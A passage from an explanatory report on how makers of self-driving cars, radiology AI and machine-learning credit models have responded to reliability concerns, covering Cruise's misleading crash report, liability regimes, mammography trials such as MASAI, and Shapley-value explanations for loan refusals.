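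The cars had already shown faults. In March 2023 one ran into the back of an articulated bus because its software estimated the position of the rear from the dimensions of an ordinary bus and disregarded correct laser sensor data. Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA who later testified for the Benavides plaintiffs, describes the crash in IEEE Spectrum's *What Self-Driving Cars Tell Us About AI Risks*.

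On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a Cruise car, which ran over her and stopped. An engineering firm found that the software mistook the collision for a side impact, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident*, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her underneath it for 20 feet.

#### What Cruise told the regulators

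The next morning Cruise employees described the crash to NHTSA without mentioning the dragging. They tried to play a video, but a technical problem cut off the part that showed it. That afternoon Cruise filed a written report that also omitted the dragging. Cruise gave NHTSA the complete video the same day but did not correct the written account, even in a follow-up report ten days after the crash.

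California suspended Cruise's driverless permit later that month. Cruise stopped driverless service nationwide, Vogt resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off about a quarter of its staff.

Quinn Emanuel, the law firm Cruise hired to investigate, blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but concluded that nobody had intended to deceive them. It found that Cruise had wanted to let the video show what had happened without explaining it, and had been preoccupied with making sure the media knew that a human driver had hit the woman first. That was true, but Cruise could have prevented the dragging that followed.

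In November 2024 Cruise accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to influence its investigation, according to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California). It agreed to pay $500,000, set up a safety compliance programme and report on it every year. In return, prosecutors put the case on hold for three years. The admission is hard to reconcile with the law firm's finding, and it is a good reason to be cautious about investigations that companies pay for. Still, the law firm's investigation was far from a whitewash, since Cruise published the findings and prosecutors counted this in the company's favour.

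#### General Motors withdraws

In December 2024 GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion since buying the company in 2016. It moved Cruise's technical work to driver assistance for private cars. GM cited growing competition and the time and money needed to expand.

The fine was 0.005% of what GM had spent, so it could hardly have influenced the decision. Losing the permit mattered far more, because it stopped Cruise from growing while Waymo kept adding cities. During the delay, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they behave after a collision, hired a chief safety officer and resumed testing with people at the wheel. But a delay gives a firm a reason to pay for safety only while the owner still expects the product to make money. GM stopped expecting that and went back to selling systems that a driver must supervise.

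### Makers that accept liability

Volvo's chief executive said in 2015 that the company would accept full liability whenever one of its cars was driving itself. The promise cost Volvo nothing at the time, and ten years later the company still had no such car on sale.

Mercedes-Benz went further with Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system it sold in Germany from 2022 and in parts of the United States from late 2023. While it was on, the driver could legally look away from the road and watch a film. Mercedes said it would take responsibility for a crash if the system was at fault and the driver had used it properly. The driver still had to take over within ten seconds of an alert.

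Mercedes limited the risk it had accepted. In the United States, Drive Pilot worked only up to 40 mph, in daylight and good weather, in heavy traffic on motorways that Mercedes had mapped in detail. It also needed a laser sensor and backup steering and brakes. A Tesla owner could use Full Self-Driving on almost any road, because the owner was responsible for the result.

The German newspaper *Handelsblatt* reported in January 2026 that Mercedes was leaving Drive Pilot out of the revised S-Class because demand was low and the system was expensive to build. Mercedes turned to a Level 2 system, which also works on city streets but makes the driver responsible again. It has said it will return to Level 3 with a more capable version.

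Customers may simply not have wanted to pay $2,500 a year for something that worked only in traffic jams, so it would be wrong to blame the product's failure on Mercedes accepting liability. But the limits that made the product dull also made Mercedes willing to accept that liability. A careful maker is at a disadvantage as long as a competitor can offer a system that works in many more situations by leaving the driver responsible.

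#### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain has tried to settle by law who is responsible when a car drives itself. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorise a car as self-driving only if it meets safety principles that aim for at least the standard of a careful and competent human driver. A company must then take legal responsibility for how the car drives. The person in the driving seat can't be prosecuted for dangerous driving or speeding while the system is in control, but must still take over when properly asked and keep the car insured. If the car injures someone while driving itself, a 2018 law makes the insurer pay the victim first, then lets it recover the money from the manufacturer.

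The Act also makes it an offence to market a car in a way that could confuse people about whether it can drive itself safely without supervision. A company can be guilty of a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or leaves out something important, and so can a senior manager who allowed it. The penalties rise if the missing information contributed to a death or serious injury. A report like Cruise's could therefore lead to prison for an executive as well as a fine for the company.

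The government plans to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows whether it will make cars safer. The protection from prosecution covers only cars that the government has authorised, so it would not have helped Vasquez, who was supervising a prototype, and it does not help the driver of a Level 2 car. A maker can stay outside most of the Act by continuing to sell a supervised system, as long as it doesn't suggest that the car can drive itself.

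## Radiology AI: who paid for the evidence and who answers for a missed finding

Most radiology AI resembles a Level 2 car, because a person checks its work and answers for the result. The software marks a possible tumour or moves an urgent scan up the queue, and a radiologist reads the images and signs the report. Makers could therefore sell it long before anyone would have trusted it to work alone. Hospitals still had to find out whether it helped their patients, and governments and charities paid for much of the best research on that question.

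### How much of the delay was about reliability

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, predicted that computers would replace radiologists within five years. The number of radiologists has grown, and Knowable Magazine reports a projection that it will rise by at least 26% over the next three decades. AI has spread too. The FDA lists more than a thousand radiology AI products, and most British radiology departments use some.

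Both could grow because most products do one narrow task, while a radiologist has to notice anything wrong anywhere on the scan and relate it to the patient's history. Software and radiologists also make different mistakes. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gives the example of software that finds 95% of lung nodules when radiologists find 90%. Replacing the radiologists would still mean missing nodules they would have caught, because they would find some of the 5% that the software misses. If their misses were unrelated, the two together would overlook only 0.5% of nodules. In practice they would overlook more, since some nodules are hard for both and the radiologist won't always know when to overrule the software.

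Doubts about reliability explain fairly well why AI seldom reads scans alone, since even its users in the 2020 American survey rarely trusted it to do so. They explain less of why software that only assists radiologists has sold slowly. Antonissen, Tryfonos and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, list data privacy, poor integration with hospital systems and an unclear financial return among the main barriers, but consider uncertainty about clinical value the most important. Clinical value overlaps with reliability, but a program that detected every large brain bleed could still be worth little to a hospital whose radiologists never miss one.

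### Why good test results may not carry over

A model learns whatever separates sick patients from healthy ones in its training images, and some of those differences have nothing to do with disease. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, trained a model on X-rays from two American institutions. About 34% of the X-rays from one showed pneumonia, against about 1% from the other. Models could identify an X-ray's source almost perfectly, so this one could score well partly by recognising the hospital. On new images from the same two institutions, it had a 93% chance of ranking a random X-ray with pneumonia above a random one without. At a third institution, the chance was only 82%.

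Scanners, settings and patients also differ between hospitals. According to *Human and Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, a review of recent research, many studies use images from a single centre and few systematically examine what happens when the images change.

Even if a model recognises disease equally well at a new hospital, a larger share of its flags will be wrong if the disease is rarer there. Suppose it flags 90% of scans that show a disease and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. If half the test scans show the disease, nine out of ten flags are right. In a clinic where 1% of patients have it, 1,000 scans produce nine correct flags and 99 false ones, so one flag in 12 is right. Radiologists who see mostly false alarms may start to ignore all the flags.

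The opposite mistake is to trust the software too much. The same review describes a large study in which AI made some radiologists more accurate and others less, particularly when the software was wrong. Training might help, but more than a quarter of doctors in a 2026 American Medical Association survey said they had received none on AI. Testing the software alone can't predict how a particular group of radiologists will use it.

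### The earlier case of computer-aided mammography

Radiologists had already used one kind of software that did better in tests than in clinics. Computer-aided detection, or CAD, marks suspicious spots on a mammogram for the radiologist to check. The FDA approved it in 1998, but by 2001 American radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of screening mammograms. In 2002 Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, increased what it paid for CAD. By 2008 radiologists used it on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms, according to *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015). The Los Angeles Times' *High-tech mammogram tool doesn’t boost cancer detection, study shows* (2015) put the figure for all American mammograms above 90%.

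The favourable early studies had mostly measured how many cancers the software marked on selected mammograms. In 2007 a group led by Joshua Fenton published a large study of ordinary clinics. It found that biopsies increased after clinics adopted CAD, but the number of cancers detected barely changed. The National Cancer Institute reported the group's estimate that, for each additional cancer found with CAD, clinics recalled 156 healthy women for more tests and performed 14 unnecessary biopsies. Fenton called it unfortunate that the software had spread so widely before anyone was certain of its benefits, but its use continued to spread.

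Lehman and colleagues examined 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. They used cancer registries to find out which women received a diagnosis within a year.

| Measure | With CAD | Without CAD |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers that radiologists caught | 85.3% | 87.3% |
| Share of women without cancer whom they correctly cleared | 91.6% | 91.4% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screenings | 4.1 | 4.1 |

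CAD did not improve accuracy on any measure, even after the researchers excluded each radiologist's first year of using it. The 107 radiologists who worked both with and without CAD caught 83.3% of cancers with it and 89.6% without it. They may have looked less carefully at places the software had not marked. But the study did not randomly assign CAD use, and Lehman and colleagues warn against relying heavily on this smaller comparison.

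The number of false marks helps explain why a program that marks most cancers might not help radiologists find more of them. On the most optimistic estimate, CAD could reveal one extra cancer per 1,000 women. To find it, a radiologist would have to pick out the one useful mark from among 2,000 to 4,000 false ones.

CAD is a clear case of a delay that ended before the reliability problem was fixed. Use took off when Medicare paid more, and there is little sign that the software had become much more useful by then. Insurers and patients were soon paying over $400 million a year for it. The makers had little reason to fund a large study that might show it didn't work. The answer on whether it worked came 17 years after approval, from registries funded by the National Cancer Institute.

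### What firms have published since

Newer software uses machine learning and often performs much better than CAD did, so the old results don't show whether it works. In *Artificial intelligence in radiology*, van Leeuwen, Schalekamp and colleagues (2021) looked for peer-reviewed evidence on 100 products with the CE mark, which a medical device needs before sale in the European Union, and found none for 64 of them. Antonissen and colleagues did the same for products on the market in March 2023.

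| | 2020 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 100 | 173 |
| Products with any peer-reviewed evidence | 36% | 66% |
| Products with evidence beyond technical performance and accuracy | 18% | 31% |
| Papers examined | 237 | 421 newer ones |
| Papers independent of the vendor | 49% | 45% |
| Papers that followed patients forward in time | 19% | 16% |

A paper counted as independent if the vendor had not helped to fund or write it. The independent share fell from 49% to 45%, a change small enough to be chance, while the number of independent papers rose from 116 in the first batch to 188 in the second. Vendors or their collaborators were still involved in more than half of the new research.

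The third row of the table combines several kinds of research, including studies of whether radiologists change their diagnosis, whether doctors change the treatment, whether patients live longer or better, and whether the software is worth its cost. It doesn't show how many products have helped patients. The 31% is an upper limit on the share of products with published research on patients' health, and the true share is probably much lower. Not every product needs such research. Van Leeuwen and colleagues think proof of accuracy may be enough for a program that only measures an organ a radiologist would otherwise measure by hand.

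Part of the improvement reflects the passage of time. Among 85 products that appear in both reviews, the share with evidence rose from 39% to 81%. Most had been new in 2020, and studies take years to publish, so many hospitals could buy the products before they could read any independent research on them.

American figures show a similar pattern. *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* examined AI devices of every kind and found that half had a reported clinical performance study when the FDA allowed them on the market, while a quarter were reported to have had none. Only 2% of the studies were randomised trials. Fewer than a third gave separate results for men and women, so hospitals often couldn't check whether the software worked equally well for both.

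In *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) looked for trials of every AI device on the FDA's list in early December 2025. They linked 34 devices to a registered trial, and companies sponsored 32 of those trials. Three trials had a main outcome that patients would notice, such as survival, serious illness or the ability to live independently. Of the 1,059 radiology devices, three had a registered trial of any kind.

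The title claims more than the method can establish. Abulibdeh and colleagues found trials through links in the FDA's summaries, so they could easily have missed one that a university began after a product went on sale. Their count is better evidence of how little the FDA and the makers tied clearance to trials than of how many trials exist.

### Recalls and missing studies

If clinical studies catch faults before sale, devices sold without such studies should be recalled more often. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) checked 950 AI devices against FDA recall records and found that makers had recalled 60 of them, some several times. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly twice the rate for all devices cleared by the same route. The most common cause was a wrong diagnosis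 or measurement. After adjusting for maker, year and medical specialty, the odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high for devices with no reported validation.

Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may push these companies to launch too early. Large companies may also sell more units and be better at noticing and reporting faults, which could explain some of the difference.

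A follow-up makes the link between studies and recalls look weaker. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that makers had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical study and 2.6% of those with one. But makers had also recalled 12.1% of devices that combine software with equipment, such as scanners with built-in AI, and only 2.1% of software-only devices. A scanner can overheat or break for reasons unrelated to AI. For a typical combined device, the statistical model estimated a 4.9% chance of recall within a year without a clinical study and a 3.7% chance with one. Both estimates were uncertain enough that the true difference could be zero.

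Recalls would be a poor measure of missed diagnoses even if the link were stronger. A hospital will soon notice if software crashes or puts one patient's result in another's file. If the software misses a small tumour, the patient may not find out for two years, and the hospital may never connect the tumour with the software. Finding such misses requires following many patients.

### The MASAI trial

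Researchers at Lund University in Sweden ran the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, the first randomised trial of modern AI in breast screening. European programmes normally have two radiologists read each mammogram, but many countries don't have enough radiologists. The researchers tested whether AI could safely remove the need for most second readings.

Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four screening sites to have their mammograms read with or without AI. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, Transpara, a program made by the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read each mammogram that scored 9 or less, and two read each one that scored 10. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious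 areas. Radiologists were told to examine the mammogram themselves before displaying these marks. They were also told to recall women in roughly the top 1% of risk unless the alarm was obviously false, but a person always made the final decision.

An early safety check covered the first 80,033 women. Screening found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.1 without it, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review. The difference was just short of statistical significance, but there was no sign that fewer readings had led to fewer cancers found. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) then reported detection and workload for the whole trial in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*. In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main result, on cancers that screening had missed, in *Interval cancer,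 sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*.

| Result | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 | 93 |

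Screening with AI found 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings and almost the same number of false alarms. These results are much better than any the large studies found for CAD. One difference is that Transpara also identified mammograms that were unlikely to show cancer, so radiologists could concentrate on the others.

#### Interval cancers

The cancers in the last row of the table are interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. They tend to be aggressive, and a radiologist could have seen some of them. The researchers aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial met its aim because the top of that range is below 1.20. But the range also includes 1, so the 12% difference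 could easily be chance, and the trial did not establish that AI reduced interval cancers.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found later, and those women benefited from earlier treatment. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women had surgery or drugs they didn't need. It is fairly reassuring that most of the extra cancers were invasive and that AI did not increase detection of the least dangerous type of early growth in the milk ducts. But the largest increase among invasive cancers was in the slowest-growing grade, and both groups had about the same number of cancers already at stage 2 or beyond. Results from the next round of screening would help, because if AI mainly finds dangerous cancers early, that round should find fewer advanced ones.

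The same puzzle affects the finding by Gommers and colleagues that screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it. They divided the number of cancers found at screening by that number plus the number of interval cancers, so finding a harmless cancer raises the percentage just as much as finding a deadly one.

Hospitals elsewhere may also get different results. The trial used one make of mammography machine and mostly experienced radiologists, in a country that recalls few women. It tested version 1.7 of Transpara, and ScreenPoint has since released newer ones. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, a study of Norwegian mammograms, found that version 2.1 gave the top score to 93.5% of cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1% with version 1.7. Both versions gave the top score to about 45% of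 interval cancers. The newer version seems better at spotting cancers that radiologists already find, but this doesn't show that it would do better in another trial like MASAI.

#### Who paid for the trial

The Swedish Cancer Society (a charity), Sweden's regional cancer centres and government funds for clinical research paid for the study. Hernström and colleagues state that the funders had no part in designing the study or interpreting the data. They thank ScreenPoint for technical support but do not list it as a funder. The lead researcher, Kristina Lång, had served on an advisory board for Siemens Healthineers, which makes scanners. None of the other authors declared a competing interest.

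ScreenPoint had contributed to earlier research, and is listed among the author affiliations on *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?* (Lång, Hofvind and colleagues, 2021). The researchers ran AI on the previous mammograms of 429 women with interval cancer. This kind of study is much cheaper than a trial because the mammograms already exist. It can suggest that AI would have noticed a cancer, but it can't show whether a radiologist would have acted on the warning.

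ScreenPoint helped with a cheap early study, while charities and taxpayers paid for the expensive trial, whose results could have hurt the company. This made the trial more credible. ScreenPoint also gained some of the best evidence in the industry without paying for the trial. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that many Swedish regions have already begun to use AI for screening.

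ScreenPoint Medical's *What MASAI reinforces about AI in USA screening mammography* (2026) says that the company's software contributed to a 12% reduction in the rate of interval cancers. This is a mild case of safety marketing, because the counts are accurate but the trial could not rule out an increase of up to 18%. Lund University's own announcement also gives the 12% figure without the uncertainty.

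### Who answers for a missed finding

Even in MASAI, a radiologist read every mammogram and decided whether to recall the woman. Makers of radiology AI normally describe their products in a way that keeps this responsibility with the doctor, and the FDA's rules also keep it there. The FDA defines software that both detects and helps diagnose disease, for instance, as not meant to replace a clinician's full review. Triage software has an even narrower official purpose, to change the order in which radiologists read scans.

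These labels can make patients safer if they lead radiologists to look at the whole image. They also help the maker argue in court that nobody should have relied on the software alone. But a hospital may have bought the software so that its radiologists could read faster, which is hard to do while checking everything as if the software weren't there.

Contracts can shift more of the cost. In a disclaimer, the vendor says it doesn't promise accurate results. In an indemnity, either the hospital or the vendor agrees to pay claims against the other. Suppose a patient wins $1 million because a radiologist and a program both missed a tumour, and the court holds the vendor 40% responsible. If the hospital has indemnified the vendor, it pays the vendor's $400,000 as well as its own share. If the vendor has indemnified the hospital for software errors, the vendor may have to pay that $400,000 and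 perhaps more. Mello and Guha (2024), in *Understanding Liability Risk from Using Health Care Artificial Intelligence Tools*, advise hospitals to negotiate these terms before buying. Large hospital groups can probably do so more easily than small clinics. Most of the contracts are private, so it is hard to tell how often either kind of indemnity appears.

#### Malpractice and product liability

In an American malpractice case, the patient has to show that the doctor gave worse care than a reasonably competent colleague would have, and that this caused the injury. Radiologists who use AI are held to the same standard. A radiologist who accepts a wrong all-clear from the software may have failed to examine the scan properly, and one who dismisses a correct warning leaves a record of it for the patient's lawyer. The radiologist's insurer or employer usually pays the damages, but the radiologist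 still has to go through the lawsuit.

Patients can also sue the maker, though this is usually harder. They may need to show that the software was defective, which requires access to it and an expert who can explain how it works. In many states, a maker can defend itself by showing that it adequately warned the doctor, because courts expect the doctor to pass on warnings and use judgement. The ordinary clearance route generally does not protect a maker from state lawsuits over a defective design, though the much more demanding approval route often does.

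European law will soon be stricter for makers. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to apply a directive that explicitly treats software as a product, which makes its producer liable for injuries from defects without proof of carelessness. If a case is too technical for a patient to prove in the ordinary way, a court may presume that the product was defective. The directive covers only products placed on the market after that date, so it will take time to see whether makers respond with better testing or higher prices.

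#### How mock jurors judged a radiologist

A maker's share of the blame may also depend on how jurors react when a doctor and a machine disagree. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, Bernstein, Sheppard and colleagues (2025) gave 1,334 American adults a short account of a lawsuit against a radiologist who had missed either a brain bleed or a cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. The table shows how many sided with the patient.

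| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| The radiologist used no AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed the problem | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI also missed it, and 1% of its all-clears are wrong | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| AI flagged the problem | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| AI flagged it, but half of its flags are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI correctly flagged a problem the radiologist missed, the share of participants siding with the patient rose by about 17 percentage points for the brain bleed and 14 for the cancer, compared with using no AI. The radiologist gained little or no protection if the AI had missed the problem too. Telling participants about the software's mistakes made them more lenient toward the radiologist in the brain bleed case. The differences in the cancer case were smaller and could have been due to chance.

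The participants read a short summary and never discussed it with each other, as a real jury would. The radiologist was also the only defendant, so the experiment can't show how jurors would divide the blame with a software company. But it suggests that buying AI could increase a radiologist's legal risk even if the AI makes patients safer. A radiologist worried about being sued might follow up every flag. With software that produces 11 false flags for each correct one, as in the earlier example, this would mean many needless tests.

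Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone fits some of these cases. A radiologist who ignores a single clear warning deserves much of the blame, but one who misses the only useful mark among thousands had little chance of finding it. The maker had much more control, because it chose how sensitive to make the software. Hospitals also have a reason to demand published error rates, since jurors are lenient towards radiologists with error-prone software and a vendor that refuses to provide the rates makes its customers harder to defend.

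### A maker that accepts liability

Digital Diagnostics, an American company formerly called IDx, carries malpractice insurance and accepts liability for its software's diagnostic errors when clinics use it as intended. Its product, now called LumineticsCore, checks photographs of the back of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. A general practice can take the photographs and get a result without an eye specialist reading them. The American Medical Association has said since 2019 that developers of autonomous medical AI should accept this kind of liability and insure against it.

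The company also tested the whole process before selling it. Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system for detection of diabetic retinopathy in primary care offices*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes at ten ordinary clinics, where the existing staff took the photographs. The system caught 87.2% of patients with more than mild retinopathy and correctly cleared 90.7% of those without it. It had to beat targets of 85% and 82.5% set beforehand, so a bad result could have kept it off the market. The FDA allowed its sale in 2018.

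The company paid for this trial, which makes it a useful contrast with MASAI. A general practitioner can't check a retinal photograph the way a radiologist can check a mammogram, so the company could not plausibly pass responsibility for the diagnosis to anyone else. It also limited the task, as Mercedes did with its traffic-jam system, to one disease, one camera model and patients with no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy.

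Accepting liability may not have caused the careful testing. The FDA had never authorised an autonomous diagnostic system before, so the company had no similar product to compare its system with and needed clinical evidence for authorisation. It probably would have run the trial even if someone else had agreed to pay for the mistakes. At 87.2% sensitivity, the system would give about one in eight patients with the disease a false all-clear. The company's promise helps them only if they discover the error and can show that it harmed them.

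### What American regulators require

Most makers of radiology AI face a weaker requirement than the eye-screening company did, because they can still cite a similar earlier device. Abulibdeh and colleagues noted in August 2026 that FDA guidance recommends but does not require trials that follow patients forward in time, even for high-risk technologies. A device that never had such a trial can serve as the comparison for the next one, so several generations of products can be cleared without one. Investors often reward clearance more than proof of benefit, and insurers may pay for a cleared device without asking for that proof.

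Some rules have loosened. Since 2022, American law has allowed the FDA to approve a plan for future changes along with the original device. The maker can then make those changes to its model without applying again. This could get improvements to patients sooner, but it makes continued monitoring more important, because evidence from an old version can't rule out a fault in a new one, as with Waymo's mileage. In January 2026 the FDA also relaxed its guidance on some software that gives doctors advice. Software that analyses medical images gained little from this, because the law still treats it as a medical device.

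It is too early to say whether the looser guidance has changed the evidence firms collect. The count of 34 devices with registered trials ends in December 2025, a month before the guidance came out, and trials take years. The safety gains Rogers found after the FDA removed a review requirement may not carry over to radiology AI, because a patient injured by ventilator tubing can identify the cause much more easily than one whose tumour a program missed.

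Europe, by contrast, has required more clinical evidence and continued monitoring after sale since May 2021, under its Medical Device Regulation. The number of new radiology AI products fell from 44 in 2020 to 24 in 2021 and four in 2022. Antonissen and colleagues attribute this partly to the regulation and partly to a crowded market that had become less attractive to investors. The share of products with published evidence rose over the same period, but the share of papers on anything beyond technical performance and accuracy stayed at about a quarter. The stricter rules may have led firms to collect better evidence that they haven't published. Firms must submit evidence to obtain the CE mark but don't have to publish it, so a hospital choosing between two products may never see it.

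### Judging the industry's response

Under the six-step test, the answer depends a great deal on the product.

| Product | Who paid for the main clinical study | When its results came | Who mainly answers for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAD for mammograms | The American government, through cancer registries | Years after wide sale | The radiologist |
| Transpara | Swedish charities and public funds | After sale had begun | The radiologist |
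| LumineticsCore | The company | Before sale | The company |

Concerns about reliability probably didn't hold back CAD sales for long, because higher payments were enough to make the product common. The case is therefore little help in judging whether a reliability delay leads to safety work. It does show that makers feel little pressure to prove a benefit once customers are buying. Use kept rising after the unfavourable results of 2007, so even bad evidence did not keep the product off the market.

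Transpara is the best example of safer care, measured by people the vendor did not pay, although the trial has not yet shown that fewer women die. Doubts about reliability mattered because screening programmes were reluctant to give up the second reader without a trial, but the public paid most of the cost of resolving those doubts. ScreenPoint deserves credit for building software that could pass the trial, though it might well have built it without that pressure because it also sells better detection.

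LumineticsCore is the case closest to Aschenbrenner's argument. Its maker could not sell an autonomous system until it had shown that the system worked, so it paid for a trial that could have failed. But it is only one product, and most firms entered the market more easily by keeping a doctor in charge.

Hospitals could put more pressure on these firms, as they did on makers of CT scanners after the radiation overdoses. But a scanner can display its dose immediately, while a hospital may need years of follow-up to discover what its AI has missed. Few hospitals screen enough people to do this alone. At the rates in MASAI, a hospital that screened 10,000 women would see about 16 interval cancers with AI and 18 without it, too small a difference to distinguish from chance. Sweden could run the trial because it had a public screening programme, a cancer registry and a willing funder. European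 makers already have to monitor how their products perform after sale. If they had to publish the results in a form that hospitals could combine, buyers would be much better able to refuse software that doesn't help.

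## Credit scoring: explanations, discrimination tests and what happened when the rules changed

A lender finds out fairly soon when it has lent to someone who can't repay, but it rarely learns when its model has turned down someone who would have repaid. That person borrows elsewhere on worse terms or goes without, and the lender's records show only a refusal. Lenders therefore have their own reasons to pay for better predictions of default, but much less reason to look for good borrowers they turned away. Much of the pressure to look came from discrimination law, and in 2025 and 2026 the US government removed a large part of that pressure. Lenders' response should help show how much of their discrimination testing depended on it.

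### What held machine learning back

Machine learning made several rules harder for lenders to satisfy. Lenders must explain refusals and avoid discriminating, and a complex model can find patterns that stand in for race or sex without anyone intending it. Under guidance from 2011, bank supervisors also expected a bank to have people who had not built a model challenge it before use, check that it relied on sensible relationships and monitor it afterwards. *Show your workings*, a Risk.net article, reports that most banks kept machine learning out of their core lending because self-learning models were hard to explain to regulators and senior managers.

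Discrimination law and the duty to explain refusals cover every kind of lender, so they can't by themselves explain why banks moved more slowly than online lenders. Upstart, whose models assess borrowers for other lenders, introduced its platform in 2014, according to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024). Earnest, a student loan company, has used AI-based models since 2014, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M over AI* (2025). Twelve years later, FinRegLab wrote only that "a number of banks" had begun adjusting their practices to support machine learning. Banks face the closest supervision and tend to prefer models with fewer inputs than the thousands some online lenders use. Uncertainty about what regulators wanted affected smaller and mid-sized banks most, because they have less money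 and fewer specialists.

Good adoption figures are scarce. The Experian and Forrester survey covered no American markets, and FinRegLab describes American banks without counting them.

Part of the delay did concern reliability. A lender knows whether its past borrowers repaid, but not whether the people it refused would have. A model can therefore perform well on old loans and badly on the applicants whom machine learning is supposed to help. Developers can estimate how refused applicants would have behaved, but the methods are complex and depend on assumptions that the lender can't fully check without lending to some of those applicants.

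Waiting had a cost too. In simulations by FinRegLab, machine learning raised approval rates by up to 4% at the levels of risk that mainstream lenders accept. At 2023 volumes, a 4% rise would mean about two million more credit card accounts and 150,000 more mortgages. In the incentive model, the income lenders lost by going without this business gave them a reason to solve the explanation problem.

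### How a lender computes its reasons

Lenders increasingly use Shapley values, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised in the 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who contributed. In credit scoring, they measure how much each fact about an applicant contributes to the gap between that applicant's predicted risk and the average.

Suppose the average risk of default is 5%. An applicant has two bad marks, A (a recent missed payment) and B (a high card balance). The model predicts a 9% risk with A alone, 7% with B alone and 15% with both. The marks add 4 and 2 percentage points separately but 10 together, so there is no obvious way to split the total between them. The Shapley method adds the marks in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the predicted risk.

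| Order | Points credited to A | Points credited to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 9 − 5 = 4 | 15 − 9 = 6 |
| B first, then A | 15 − 7 = 8 | 7 − 5 = 2 |
| Average | 6 | 4 |

The missed payment gets 6 points and the card balance gets 4, so the missed payment comes first on the notice. For a model with n factors, the credit for factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ].

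Here S is any set of the other factors, |S| is the number of factors in it, and v(S) is the model's prediction when it uses only those factors. The first bracket is the share of all orders in which exactly the factors in S come before factor i. The second is how much the prediction changes when factor i is added to S. With 20 factors there are more than two quintillion orders, so practical tools exploit the model's structure to shorten the calculation or sample some of the orders.

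The lender still has to turn the numbers into a useful notice. FinRegLab gives the example of an applicant whose four largest contributions are late payments on bank cards and shop cards over 30 and 90 days, worth 0.2, 0.2, 0.15 and 0.15. A notice with four reasons would list late card payments four times. Shapley values can be added together, so the lender can combine these into one reason worth 0.7 and use the other three for high use of available credit (0.2), high unsecured balances (0.1) and a recent bankruptcy (0.1). Too much grouping, however, can produce a vague reason that hides what the model did.

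### Why a reason explains the model and not the borrower

A Shapley value measures how much an input contributed to a model's prediction, not whether that input would cause the borrower to default. A model may weight shop-card balances heavily because people often run them up after losing a job. The notice would list the balances as a reason, but the job loss would be the cause of the risk, so paying off the card would do little to reduce it.

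The method also doesn't show how much the prediction would improve if the applicant fixed the problem. In the example, removing the missed payment lowers the risk from 15% to 7%, a fall of 8 points, although the method attributed only 6 to it. Removing the card balance instead lowers the risk by 6 points, compared with the 4 attributed to it. Both falls are larger than the attributed amounts because having both problems adds extra risk, which disappears when either one is removed.

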